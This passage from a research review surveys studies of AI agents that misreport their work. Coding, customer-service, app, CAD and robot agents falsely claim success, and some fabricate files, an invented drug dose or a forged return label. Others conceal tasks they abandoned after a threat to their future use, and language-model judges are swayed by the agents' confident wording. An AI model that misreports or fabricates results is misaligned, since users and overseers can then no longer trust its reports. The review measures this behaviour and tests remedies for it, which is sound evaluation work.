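Cuadron and Gupta had a model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, write each specification with access to the tests but not the developers' solution. Models from three families then compared each specification with its tests, and two of those models rewrote the ones that failed. The researchers kept only specifications that all three accepted. They also removed 14 chains after finding that a hidden test depended on how the developers had written an earlier part. But the models checking the specifications could see the tests, which makes it easier to read a missing detail into vague text, and no human has yet reviewed a sample of the specifications.

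Some results do suggest faulty requests. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected by chance. Difficult requests would produce this pattern, but so would unclear ones. On cleo's request 9, four other models failed the same two tests as GPT-5.6 on their first attempts, and five passed.

GPT-5.6 examined all 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 then re-ran the 1,733 cases where GPT-5.6 had suspected the benchmark or named no cause. It attributed 795 of these, about one in six of all failures, to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. That number is uncertain, because GPT-5.6 and the older Claude Fable 5 chose the same cause only 55% of the time when both labelled an earlier sample. Nearly all of the 4,787 requests were possible, since another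 model or attempt had passed 96% of them from a correct starting point, but their text may still have been unclear.

Removing one failure in six would only modestly raise the share of chains with no failures. If those failures are spread evenly, cutting a 3% failure rate to 2.5% raises that share from 54% to 60%, and cutting a 6% rate to 5% raises it from 29% to 36%.

An agent can also undo earlier work because its tests are out of date. In lkml, a library for reading and writing a data-modelling language, Fable 5 found two of the project's own tests failing and changed the code to make them pass. This broke behaviour that requests 2 and 3 had asked for. The developers had updated both tests as part of request 2, but only the grader had the updated versions. In a real project, the agent would normally have had them too.

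The missing tests may explain many of the failures. In a separate comparison that started from correct code, Cuadron and Gupta let the agent see the developers' tests for earlier requests. Success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, which failed only about 5% to 7% of the time without them. The agents could use the visible tests to detect regressions, but the tests also revealed names and conventions that the next hidden tests required, so the gain didn't come only from better checking.

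## Service and app agents: final reports that contradict the database

An agent that handles customer requests leaves a more direct record of its work than a coding agent, whose mistakes may stay hidden until someone writes the right test. If a service agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, the company's database will show whether it has. Advani used such records to compare what agents claimed with what they had done in two public collections of runs.

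### A closing sentence and a status field

The larger collection comes from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to it and uses tools that read and change the company's records. A program then compares the final state with the one the task specifies. Advani took 9,876 graded runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, of which 1,730 had failed. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

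Advani classified the agent's claim in each failed run by searching its closing message for two sets of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" count as false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human" count as honest failure. A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, is ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success (% of failures) | Honest failure (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
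|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 45–48% for airline and retail. False successes make up about 10% of all runs in those two domains and 0.4% in telecom. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 88% of such claims were true in airline and retail, and over 99% in telecom.

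The second collection comes from AppWorld, where agents use code to operate simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and tests check the stored data afterwards. The agent reports "success" or "fail" in a status field, so its claim needs no interpretation. Advani started from 8,190 published runs by four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) in four harness designs. Advani dropped two of the designs because they always write "success" when they finish, and also dropped 3,120 runs with no recorded status. That left 1,879 failed runs with an explicit claim. The agent claimed success in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

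Some of the tau2-bench claims may be partly true. The phrase search covers only the closing message, and a failing grade means only that the final state is wrong somewhere. An agent that cancelled a booking but refunded the wrong amount could end with "your booking has been cancelled" and count as a false success, although the database shows the cancellation. A hand check of 200 messages agreed with 91.5% of the labels, so the phrases identify the tone of a message reliably. It is unknown how many of the 616 false successes were weaker substitutes and how many were claims about something that never happened.

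### Why the rates run from 3% to 76%

The 75.8% depends heavily on which runs Advani kept. A run that stops without writing a status makes no false claim. If all 3,120 such runs were failures in the two remaining designs, false claims would make up only 29% of the failures. The tau2-bench percentages count ambiguous messages among the failures, and excluding them raises the share for airline and retail from 47% to about 60%. The two benchmarks may therefore differ much less than their headline figures suggest, though Advani doesn't compare them directly.

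The agents also have different ways to stop. A service agent can hand the customer over to a human or end with a question such as "shall I proceed?" Both count as honest failures, although an agent that asks the question hasn't admitted failure. An AppWorld agent has to finish by choosing one of two words.

Telecom is also dual-control, which means the simulated customer can check the state independently, whereas in the single-control airline and retail domains only the agent can change the records. A telecom agent that wrongly says a phone is working again will probably hear at once that it isn't. Advani hypothesizes that this is why 79% of failed telecom runs end with an admission or a handover. The hypothesis fits Cuadron and Gupta's finding that one message from outside led coding agents to repair some of their unnoticed mistakes. But telecom is the only dual-control domain in tau2-bench,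 it has 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from those in the other domains in many ways.

The rate of false success also varied by model. In tau2-bench, false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30–35% of the two Claude models' failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers. In its false successes, it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking the record.

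In AppWorld, the rate was highest on the easiest tasks (88%) and lowest on the hardest (70%). Agents that falsely claimed success on an easy task made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. The agent typically read a lot of data, changed nothing and then wrote "success". The rate was also lower for shopping tasks on Amazon (65%) than for music tasks on Spotify (94.5%), perhaps because a rejected order produces an obvious error.

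### Judges that rely on the agent's own account

Real customer requests don't come with a prepared correct answer, so companies often have a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani used five models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge labeled the task complete or not and gave its confidence in that label. Advani converted the label and confidence into a failure score s, so "complete" with a confidence of 0.9 becomes a score of 0.1.

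The measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(s_false > s_real) + ½ Pr(s_false = s_real)

The best score across five prompts was 0.640, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved it as a judge when Advani removed the agent's closing message, compared with 0.576 when the message was included. Three of the other four judges also did better without the message. Sonnet scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, so missing information about the task doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

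Advani blames the judges' errors on confident language, and three of the judges did score runs with confident wording 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "complete" than runs with wording that admitted failure. All five judges also gave higher failure scores to failed runs in which the agent admitted failure than to failed runs in which it claimed success. Advani treats this as a mistake, but a judge can reasonably be surer about a failure that the agent admits. The result does suggest that the judges relied on the agent's own account, even though that account was what needed checking.

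The best judge's AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld is weaker evidence than it looks, because Advani's comparison included no successful runs. The AUROC measures how well the judges separated false successes from honest failures, so a perfect judge would mark all of these runs as failed and score about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.37 is stronger evidence, because it means that the model usually rated false successes as more complete than honest failures. Its score fell to 0.27 when the prompt included a reminder that an agent that only reads data can't have changed anything. Advani suggests that judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of success. That fits the hardest tasks, where false successes involved more calls than honest failures (51 against 34), but not the easiest tasks, where they involved fewer.

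As an alternative, Advani trained small classifiers on word patterns. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data. The paper also reports that when each method flags a tenth of the runs, a classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the precision figures published with it imply that false successes made up about 45% of the runs in the judge's test, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge would catch only 22% of the false successes in its test by flagging a tenth of the runs.

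AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, so the classifier's advantage over the judges on that measure is real. But the classifier has learned how false successes are worded in one setting. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. When Advani rewrote honest closing messages in a confident style, 20–25% of the verdicts changed, for both classifiers and judges.

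### Giving the agent a way to check the final state

The other approach is to check the stored record, which is sometimes the only way to find out what happened. Suppose an agent sends a payment, the service records it, and the reply gets lost on the way back. The agent sees a timeout, exactly as it would if the payment had never arrived. Wang (2026) points out in *Callability Is Not Operability* that better reasoning can't distinguish the two cases, so the agent has to query the state.

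Wang tested how much such a query helps. The harness falsified some tool replies, reporting success when the requested state did not exist or failure when it did. Each task ran in two versions with the same model, starting state and fault, but only in one did the tools give the agent reliable evidence of whether the requested state existed. A final claim counted as wrong if it disagreed with the real state, whether it claimed success or failure.

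Over 144 matched pairs, the check lowered the rate of wrong final claims by 0.28 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.38), a net reduction of 40 wrong claims. The rate fell by 0.48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus. It did not change for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough in its reports to avoid these errors.

In a smaller test, the agent's action had completed only some parts of a task, and the tool's reply overstated the result. This is the closest case to a weaker substitute, because part of the requested change had been made. The check lowered the rate of wrong claims by 0.52 (interval 0.26 to 0.78), but the test had only 27 pairs, so this is a net difference of 14 claims.

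Both effects are large partly because of the design. Wang created the faults, and in the version without the check, the agent had no way to detect them. The results therefore don't measure how often tools mislead agents in practice. The agents were also given a ready-made check, so they didn't have to decide which condition to test. An agent that writes its own check can test the wrong condition, like the agent that timed a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real program. But when these agents had a reliable check of the right condition, they mostly used it and corrected their claims.

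### Fabrication after a failure

In Wang's experiment, an agent with no access to the check was misinformed. Other agents have evidence that they failed but still report success, and this problem needs a different remedy.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs of command-line agents. The agents used seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people checked each run. The annotations mark the step of the decisive error (median step 7), the step after which the agent never got back on course (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16).

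Many of these agents were plainly mistaken. One agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed silently, and the agent took the empty output as success. It built an entire website in the wrong place and saw no error until step 23. Anything it claimed before then would have been false but sincere, in the sense that nothing in its record contradicted it.

In 26% of the failed runs, however, the agent fabricated success, which Zhao and colleagues define as claiming results or completion with fake evidence. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, which they identified in hindsight as the step after which the agent made no successful correction. The median case began exactly there. They infer that fabrication is a response to failure and not its cause. The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an agent that starts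 inventing results has usually stopped trying to correct anything. The start of a fabrication would therefore often be the point of no return by definition.

In the same data, about 72% of the failed runs contained a visible error signal, nearly the same share as among the successful runs (74%). But agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. An agent can overlook a signal, so an ignored error message doesn't prove that the agent knowingly misreported the result.

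### Broken tools and missing files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, set up failures that an agent could hardly miss. They call the behaviour upward deception, after research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. If g is the user's goal, R the final report and τ the full record of the run, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it occurs when

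Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

The definition covers any case in which the agent's final report looks successful but the database record does not. A sincere mistake would also meet it, so evidence of what the agent knew has to come from the tasks.

The researchers tested 11 models on 200 tasks in five settings, such as reading a medical document to find a dose or downloading a report and analysing it. They disabled tools or left out information the agent needed, and never asked it to deceive anyone. GPT-5 judged the replies.

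| Setting | What the agent did | Average (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5 | 27.5–97.5 |
| File lacks the information | Answered without saying so | 76.4 | 55–90 |
| File unreadable, similar file nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6 | 2.5–90 |
| No download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.1 | 30–97.5 |
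| No download tool | Passed off its own text as the file | 22.3 | 5–42.5 |
| Requested document does not exist | Did not report this | 60.7 | 0–82.5 |
| Requested document does not exist | Passed off its own text as the file | 45.0 | 0–70 |

The fabricated files are the clearest evidence. A case counted as fabrication only if the agent wrote the content itself, saved it as the requested document and gave no hint, in the file or the reply, that it was synthetic. It is hard to see how an agent could do that while believing it had downloaded the file. The logs from the reading tasks provide similar evidence. One agent's output included "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave the user a specific dose of the blood thinner Xarelto with a plausible explanation. The second row of the table is weaker evidence, since an agent might honestly think an ambiguous file supports its answer.

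GPT-5 reported the missing document every time and never presented its own text as the real document, although it often wrote a stand-in file and labelled it as synthetic. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained the model not to deceive, as described in its system card, the document in which a developer reports its own safety tests. OpenAI's tests also used sabotaged tools and impossible instructions. But the training did not carry over to every setting. When its reading tool was broken, GPT-5 answered without reporting the failure 62.5% of the time, exactly the average.

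How often the models reported failures depended heavily on the form of the request. Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which leaves no obvious place to report a problem. When the researchers removed that requirement for three of the models, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An explicit instruction to report problems and avoid guessing reduced them by about as much or slightly more, but each model still left between a quarter and half of the failures unreported.

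Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented the study at the ICML conference under the same title and added a simple remedy, a tool whose only purpose is to report failure. When the reading tool was broken, adding this tool reduced unreported failures from 92.5% to 25%. When the document didn't exist, fabricated files fell from 62.5% to 27.5%. The effect was much smaller when the download tool was missing, and 87.5% of failures still went unreported.

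Given the drop from 92.5% to 25%, the agent probably detected the failure in most of these tasks even in the runs without the tool, but left it out of its report. An agent that reports a failure once it has a tool for doing so has evidently detected it. This isn't proof, because the tool may also have prompted the agent to look for failures. Still, the drop suggests that some hidden failures come from a reply format that allows only for success, which is fairly easy to fix.

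### More recent models under pressure

The models in Guo and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, most of them released in 2026, on 477 modified AppWorld tasks. Each task adds a pressure that makes an honest report less convenient but still possible. For example, the agent might receive a message from a supposed authority forbidding part of the task, or a threat that it will no longer be used, or it might find that a file is corrupt.

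One task was to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and forward the email with the return label to a friend. The label file was unreadable, and one agent told the user so. Another wrote its own "return label" text file, gave it the original file's name, sent it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task. A benchmark that uses only these scores, or a developer who trains on them, would reward an agent for sending a useless label and hiding the problem.

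Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every run three times, using a record of what the agent had seen and done at each turn. A command's result counts as known only from the next turn, so an agent can't be blamed for a claim it made before seeing the result. The judge sorted misleading reports into three types. Falsification is an explicit claim that the record contradicts. Concealment leaves out an important fact that the agent already knew, and equivocation obscures such a fact with evasive wording. The last column below combines concealment and equivocation because only these two require evidence of prior knowledge.

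| Model | Runs with a verdict | Misleading reports | Concealment or equivocation, of those sorted by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 472 | 0% | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | 405 | 1.7% | 0 of 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 466 | 2.1% | 5 of 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 465 | 6.2% | 6 of 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 466 | 12.7% | 14 of 58 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 465 | 14.2% | 1 of 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 414 | 15.0% | 11 of 60 |
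| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 468 | 16.5% | 15 of 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 459 | 24.8% | 19 of 109 |

These rates are shares of all runs that received a verdict, while Advani's are shares of failures, so the lower numbers don't by themselves show progress. The contrast between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 on the same tasks is better evidence that the problem can shrink. GPT-6 Astra's rate is less certain because the judge reached no verdict on 72 of its runs. If all 72 were misleading, the rate would be about 17%.

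GPT-5.6 Sol made none of the false claims that Wang's check was meant to prevent, but 15% of its reports here were misleading. Evidently, a model can be cautious about a tool's reply and still not report honestly under pressure.

Only 71 of the 414 cases assigned a type (17%) are concealment or equivocation. This share doesn't measure how many misreports were made knowingly, because a model can also falsify a report knowingly. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota in a mail-cleaning task, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Other falsifications are harder to interpret. GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote what looked like tool output into its reply, including identifiers for returned goods, while its real tool calls were failing. It may then have treated this text as real results.

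In one concealment case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It added the songs but abandoned the removals after a notice that threatened its future use. It then marked the task as complete and mentioned only the additions. Every sentence in such a report can be true, in which case a program that checks each claim against the database would find nothing wrong. Only a comparison with the original request would reveal that the removals were missing.

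All of these results depend on one model's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues' judge works from extracted evidence, so the agent's tone should influence it less than it did Advani's judges. Even so, the differences between models deserve more confidence than the exact rates.

### Evidence that an agent knew

In these studies, saying that an agent knew of a failure can simply mean that it had access to the information and used it. This doesn't require any view about consciousness or about whether the agent wanted to mislead anyone.

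The evidence of failure has to appear in the agent's record before the agent claims success. This rules out the agent that built a website in the wrong folder, at least until step 23, and Wang's agents when a tool returned false information that they had no means of checking.

An error message in a long record shows that an agent knew of a failure only if there is also a sign that the agent noticed it, since agents overlook many such messages. Its reasoning might mention the failure, or its next actions might make sense only as a response to it. The agent that wrote a replacement label after finding the original unreadable meets this standard. Written reasoning should be treated with some caution as evidence, because the Qwen model argued in its reasoning, without checking, that it had succeeded. An agent that convinces itself of something false is mistaken, even if it was careless.

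Finally, the report has to omit or contradict information the agent had seen. This excludes the agent that wrote DONE after telling the user that the hole in its bushing was too short.

A more direct test would copy a run just before the final report. One copy would write the usual report, and the other would answer a neutral question about which of the requested changes had taken place. If the second copy listed a failure that the first left out, the agent had the information and could use it. The test would need control runs in which everything had succeeded, because the question might make an agent doubt changes it had made correctly. Guo and colleagues' failure-reporting tool is similar to this test, but it was available throughout the run and could have changed what the agent did earlier.

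Measuring a model's internal activity could also help. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the internal activity of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed transcripts of other agents' runs. On runs by Gemini agents, the probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.98. But it caught only 19% of the falsifications at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, and 57% at a threshold that raised them on 2%. The activity also came from GLM, not from the Gemini model that wrote the report, so a high score means only that a model reading the transcript can recognise the falsehood. Researchers would need to probe the Gemini model itself to learn whether it internally represented its own claim as false.

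## Computer-aided design and robots: measuring the result before claiming it

In Wang's tests with falsified tool replies, agents made fewer wrong claims when they had a reliable way to check the final state. Mechanical design allows an especially exact check because software can measure every dimension of a digital part. Rodrigues and colleagues let some agents claim completion before seeing any of these measurements, required others to see them first, and compared the two groups.

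The researchers wrote specifications for 13 ordinary parts, such as washers, flanges and stepped shafts, and paired them with 122 checks of size, hole position, volume and other properties. In each set-up, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max attempted each part three times, for a total of 156 attempts. The agent writes Python code, which a geometry kernel (the software that builds and measures solids in design programs) turns into a part.

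### Claims about code that has not run

In the single-shot set-up, the agent writes its code once and adds DONE to the same reply if it is confident. The code hasn't run yet, so the claim is a prediction. This set-up produced the 64.1% claim precision and the 14.1% silent-failure rate reported in the opening section. Agents stated an average confidence of 0.97, although 55 of their 153 claims were false.

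The silent-failure rate leaves out 33 of the 55 false claims, in which the code never produced a valid solid. Leaving them out makes sense if an engineer opens every file, but all 55 matter if another program acts on DONE without opening the file.

### Measure, then claim

The second set-up is a loop:

1. The agent writes code, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness returns the part's overall dimensions, volume, centre of mass and number of solids. For every cylindrical feature, such as a hole, it also gives the radius, position and length.
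3. The agent compares these numbers with the specification, then either revises the code or replies DONE.
4. If the agent writes DONE alongside new code, the harness rejects the claim and returns the new measurements first.

The agent gets four turns, plus one to confirm its final version. The harness never provides the target values or reports whether the part passed, so the agent still has to work out which measurement corresponds to which requirement.

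The four-hole plate from the opening section shows what the measurements add. The holes had to go through a plate 8 mm thick, but Claude Haiku 4.5, working in a single shot, made them 5 mm deep. The part failed only the check on each hole's length along its axis. Counting the holes or measuring their radius wouldn't reveal the error, because a hole that stops partway has the same radius as one that goes through. Total volume is also a weak test, since the grader allows a difference of 8%.

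If the measurement had been in the loop, the agent would have received the 5 mm figure before it could claim completion. It could still have ignored the figure, like the agent that noticed its bushing's hole was half the required length and wrote DONE anyway.

| Set-up | Attempts with a claim | Claim precision | Silent failures out of 156 | Correct parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shot | 98.1% | 64.1% | 22 | 64.1% |
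| Loop that accepts DONE with unmeasured code | not reported | 67.6% | 14 | 64.1% |
| Measure-then-claim loop | 80.8% | 96.0% | 5 | 77.6% |
| Planner, coder and checker | 57.1% | 95.5% | 4 | 61.5% |

With measure-then-claim, agents claimed success on all 121 parts they got right and on 5 of the 35 they got wrong. The paper's totals imply that 21 or 22 of the 30 unclaimed failures were valid solids with a fault, so the agents did more than notice code that crashed. But some of those runs may have reached the turn limit while the agent was still making changes.

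Rodrigues and colleagues credit the rule about claims rather than the feedback, because the second and third set-ups in the table offered the same measurements. But an agent that could write DONE with new code could end the run before seeing that code's measurements, so agents in the two set-ups probably also received different amounts of feedback. A safer conclusion is that offering measurements does little unless the harness makes the agent wait for them. The difference in precision is clear, but the difference between 14 and 5 silent failures is borderline (p = 0.056). For two of the four models, the researchers also ran the second set-up three months after the third.

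In the loop, stated confidence became better at separating correct parts from faulty ones for Haiku (AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98) and DeepSeek (from 0.65 to 0.83). For Qwen, AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, because the model always gave a confidence of 1.0.

The fourth set-up, in which one model played three roles, did worse on these parts than the simpler loop. Its checker saw the same measurements as the agent in the loop. The set-up was about as precise as the loop, but the checker held back 11 correct parts. The coder received the checker's comments instead of the raw error output, and 53 of the 60 failed attempts never produced a valid solid.

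The study's main weakness is that it has only 13 tasks. The 95% interval for the single-shot silent-failure rate runs from 5.8% to 24.4%, and the ambiguous L-shaped bracket accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures in the three main set-ups. Even without the bracket, though, measure-then-claim cut silent failures from 16 of 144 attempts to 2. The result doesn't depend on strict tolerances either, since doubling every tolerance would have eliminated only 2 of the 22 single-shot failures. The parts are standard ones that the models have probably seen often in training, so agents may do worse on unfamiliar shapes.

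### Robots with the failure in view

A robot agent rarely gets exact measurements of the finished task, so it has to judge from camera images and sensor readings whether a domino is standing or a block is in its slot. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement on 30 simulated tasks, including setting a table and inserting a graphics card. It tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. Reaching the goal doesn't end an episode, so the agent has to decide when to stop, and it never sees the scorer's result.

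Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming completion, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its failures. Both agents succeeded in about 70% of episodes, so most of their completion claims were still correct, with a claim precision of 74.0% for Claude Code and 78.2% for Codex.

In one task, the agent had to set up dominoes so that a pendulum would knock them over in a chain and ring a bell. Codex reported that it had placed four upright dominoes and that a blue one had fallen. The fallen domino was the one nearest the pendulum, so the chain couldn't start. As with the bushing, the agent mentioned the defect but still claimed the task was complete.

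Bai and colleagues tested whether such failures were visible by giving GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, the instruction, the task's hint and the last image the agent had received from each camera before its claim. The model judged success from those images alone. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex was running the same model, so for most of its false claims, the images showed the failure and the model was able to recognise it.

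The judge also confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true claims and 98.7% of Codex's. These rates partly reflect which of the 30 tasks the researchers kept. They dropped six tasks, such as playing a tune, whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, and one that neither agent completed. If claims on the remaining 23 tasks were false as often as on all 30, discarding the claims the judge rejected would raise claim precision to about 90% for Claude Code and 95% for Codex. The researchers didn't test this as a way of running the robot.

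The judge did much better than the ones Advani tested on service transcripts, perhaps because it looked at the final state and never read the agent's account of it. An agent about to finish also has a long history of plans and actions that may lead it to expect success. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. However, the harness returns new images after every reply that moves an arm, so the agent usually had a recent view.

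Some failures are also hard to see. A T-shirt folded 2 cm out of line is only about eight pixels off in the robot's head camera, so looking at the same image again may not help.

### Checking each action

Bai and colleagues also added automatic checks after each grasp and placement. One version told the agent when an action had failed, and another also retried the action. The table separately compares ways to control the robot. Its counts were calculated from the published percentages.

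| Set-up | Episodes | Failed | Failed but claimed complete | Share of failures claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action check | 60 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Report failed actions | 60 | 16 | 13 | 81.2% |
| Report and retry | 60 | 20 | 15 | 75.0% |
| One action per reply | 90 | 38 | 27 | 71.1% |
| Several actions, results only at the end | 90 | 31 | 24 | 77.4% |
| Program that can look between actions | 90 | 22 | 19 | 86.4% |

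Reports and retries lowered the share of failures that agents claimed as successes, but the number of false claims barely changed and the success rate did not rise. With retries, the success rate fell from 73.3% to 66.7%, a difference of four episodes that could easily be chance. The retries recovered a failed grasp in only 2 of 32 corrections.

The control methods show the opposite pattern. When the agent wrote programs, it claimed a larger share of its failures as complete. But it failed less often, so its false claims fell from 27 to 19, which a user would prefer.

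Action checks also have a more basic limit, because each one tests the result of a single step and the task needs a test of the final arrangement. Every domino can be standing where the robot meant to put it while the gap between two of them is too wide for the chain to continue. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes a simpler confusion between an action and its result. Agents controlling a simulated human body approached a couch, issued a "sit" command, declared themselves seated and stopped, but the hidden check found that the body was not sitting on the couch.

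### The same models, different rates

How often an agent admits failure depends heavily on the test. In *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra declared completion in 24% of its failed robot runs and gave up in the other 76%. In one run, it was loading four blocks into a box when one didn't settle into place. It tried several times to grasp the block again, then stopped and reported that it could not correct the position. Claude Opus 5.5 declared completion in 56% of its failed runs. Both rates are well below the same models' rates in Bai and colleagues' tests.

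*CodeActionBench* (2026) found false success claims in 15.0% to 34.2% of failed attempts across three combinations of model and harness, with Astra at the low end. The benchmarks use different tasks and tools, so these numbers don't show why the rates differ, and the 70.9% for Codex shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of its model. Agents may report a persistent, visible fault, such as a loose block, more readily than a missed condition.

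In four attempts in *CodeActionBench*, the robot completed the task, but the agent reached a limit on time or tool calls without claiming success.

### Reaching the goal and failing to stop

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this opposite error on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. An agent told to turn on a lamp, for example, might turn it on and then keep moving around the room until it runs out of steps. Under most success rates, this agent would score the same as one that never reached the lamp.

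The agent sees only a first-person image at each step, and nothing tells it whether an action worked. It must end with a report, such as "success", "fail" or, when the task is to identify an object's state, "on" or "off". Chen and colleagues calculate two scores for each episode:

- W = 1 if the final state meets the goal, and 0 otherwise.
- B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent ends with a report that matches the state, and 0 otherwise.

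The average gap, W − B, is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but did not report it correctly.

| Model | Goal reached (W) | Goal reached and correctly reported (B) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking mode | 30.7% | 26.4% | 4.3 |
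| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but Doubao scored more than twice as high when the score also took reports of completion into account. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but ran out of steps without reporting completion in 201 of them. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were further movements. Claim precision would not detect this failure to report, because it counts only the claims an agent makes.

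When agents correctly reported success, they usually did so within one or two steps of reaching the goal. A longer time limit would therefore probably not help much.

An agent can have a small gap and still judge its work badly. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of only 4.1 points, but it made a false report in 69.9% of episodes. It rarely failed to report a success, partly because it reported success so readily and had few successes to miss. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The agents may have misread the scene or used "success" as a default way to finish.

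Models can also omit reports or get them wrong because they have trouble with the reporting format. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero on the tasks that required it to report an object's state, because it answered only "success" or "fail" instead of "on", "off", "open" or "closed".

Chen and colleagues then told agents when an object was too far away to touch or when something blocked their path. Gemini's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 points, and it correctly reported nearly all of the additional successes. InternVL still ran out of steps without a report about as often as before. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it ended without any report 8.5 points more often, and its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points.

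## Whether models judge their own work more leniently

In the robot tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra recognised most of its own false claims of success when it looked at the final images in a fresh context. One explanation is that a model goes easy on its own work, but the agent and the judge differed in several ways. Four possible causes of leniency are easy to confuse:

- Authorship: the model produced the work it is judging.
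- Attribution: someone tells the model that the work is its own, truly or falsely.
- Shared context: the model judges the work in the conversation where it produced it.
- Shared gaps: the model lacks some ability or knowledge the task needs, so it makes the same mistake when it checks.

Most research on the subject measures self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own output above other models' output that people consider equally good. In 2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own text to some extent, and that models fine-tuned to recognise it better also preferred it more strongly.

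Whether a model appears lenient toward its own work depends on the measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a GPT judge called Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. This can happen when a judge is strict with its own answers but even stricter with others. For completion claims, it is more useful to test whether a model approves its own failures, which requires work that an independent check has graded.

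### The same patch in different parts of a conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models write patches for software issues from SWE-bench. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed, so that there would be plenty of mistakes, and graded the patches with the official tests. The models then rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10 in three arrangements:

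- Fresh context: the user's message contains the patch, without saying who wrote it.
- Previous turn: the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

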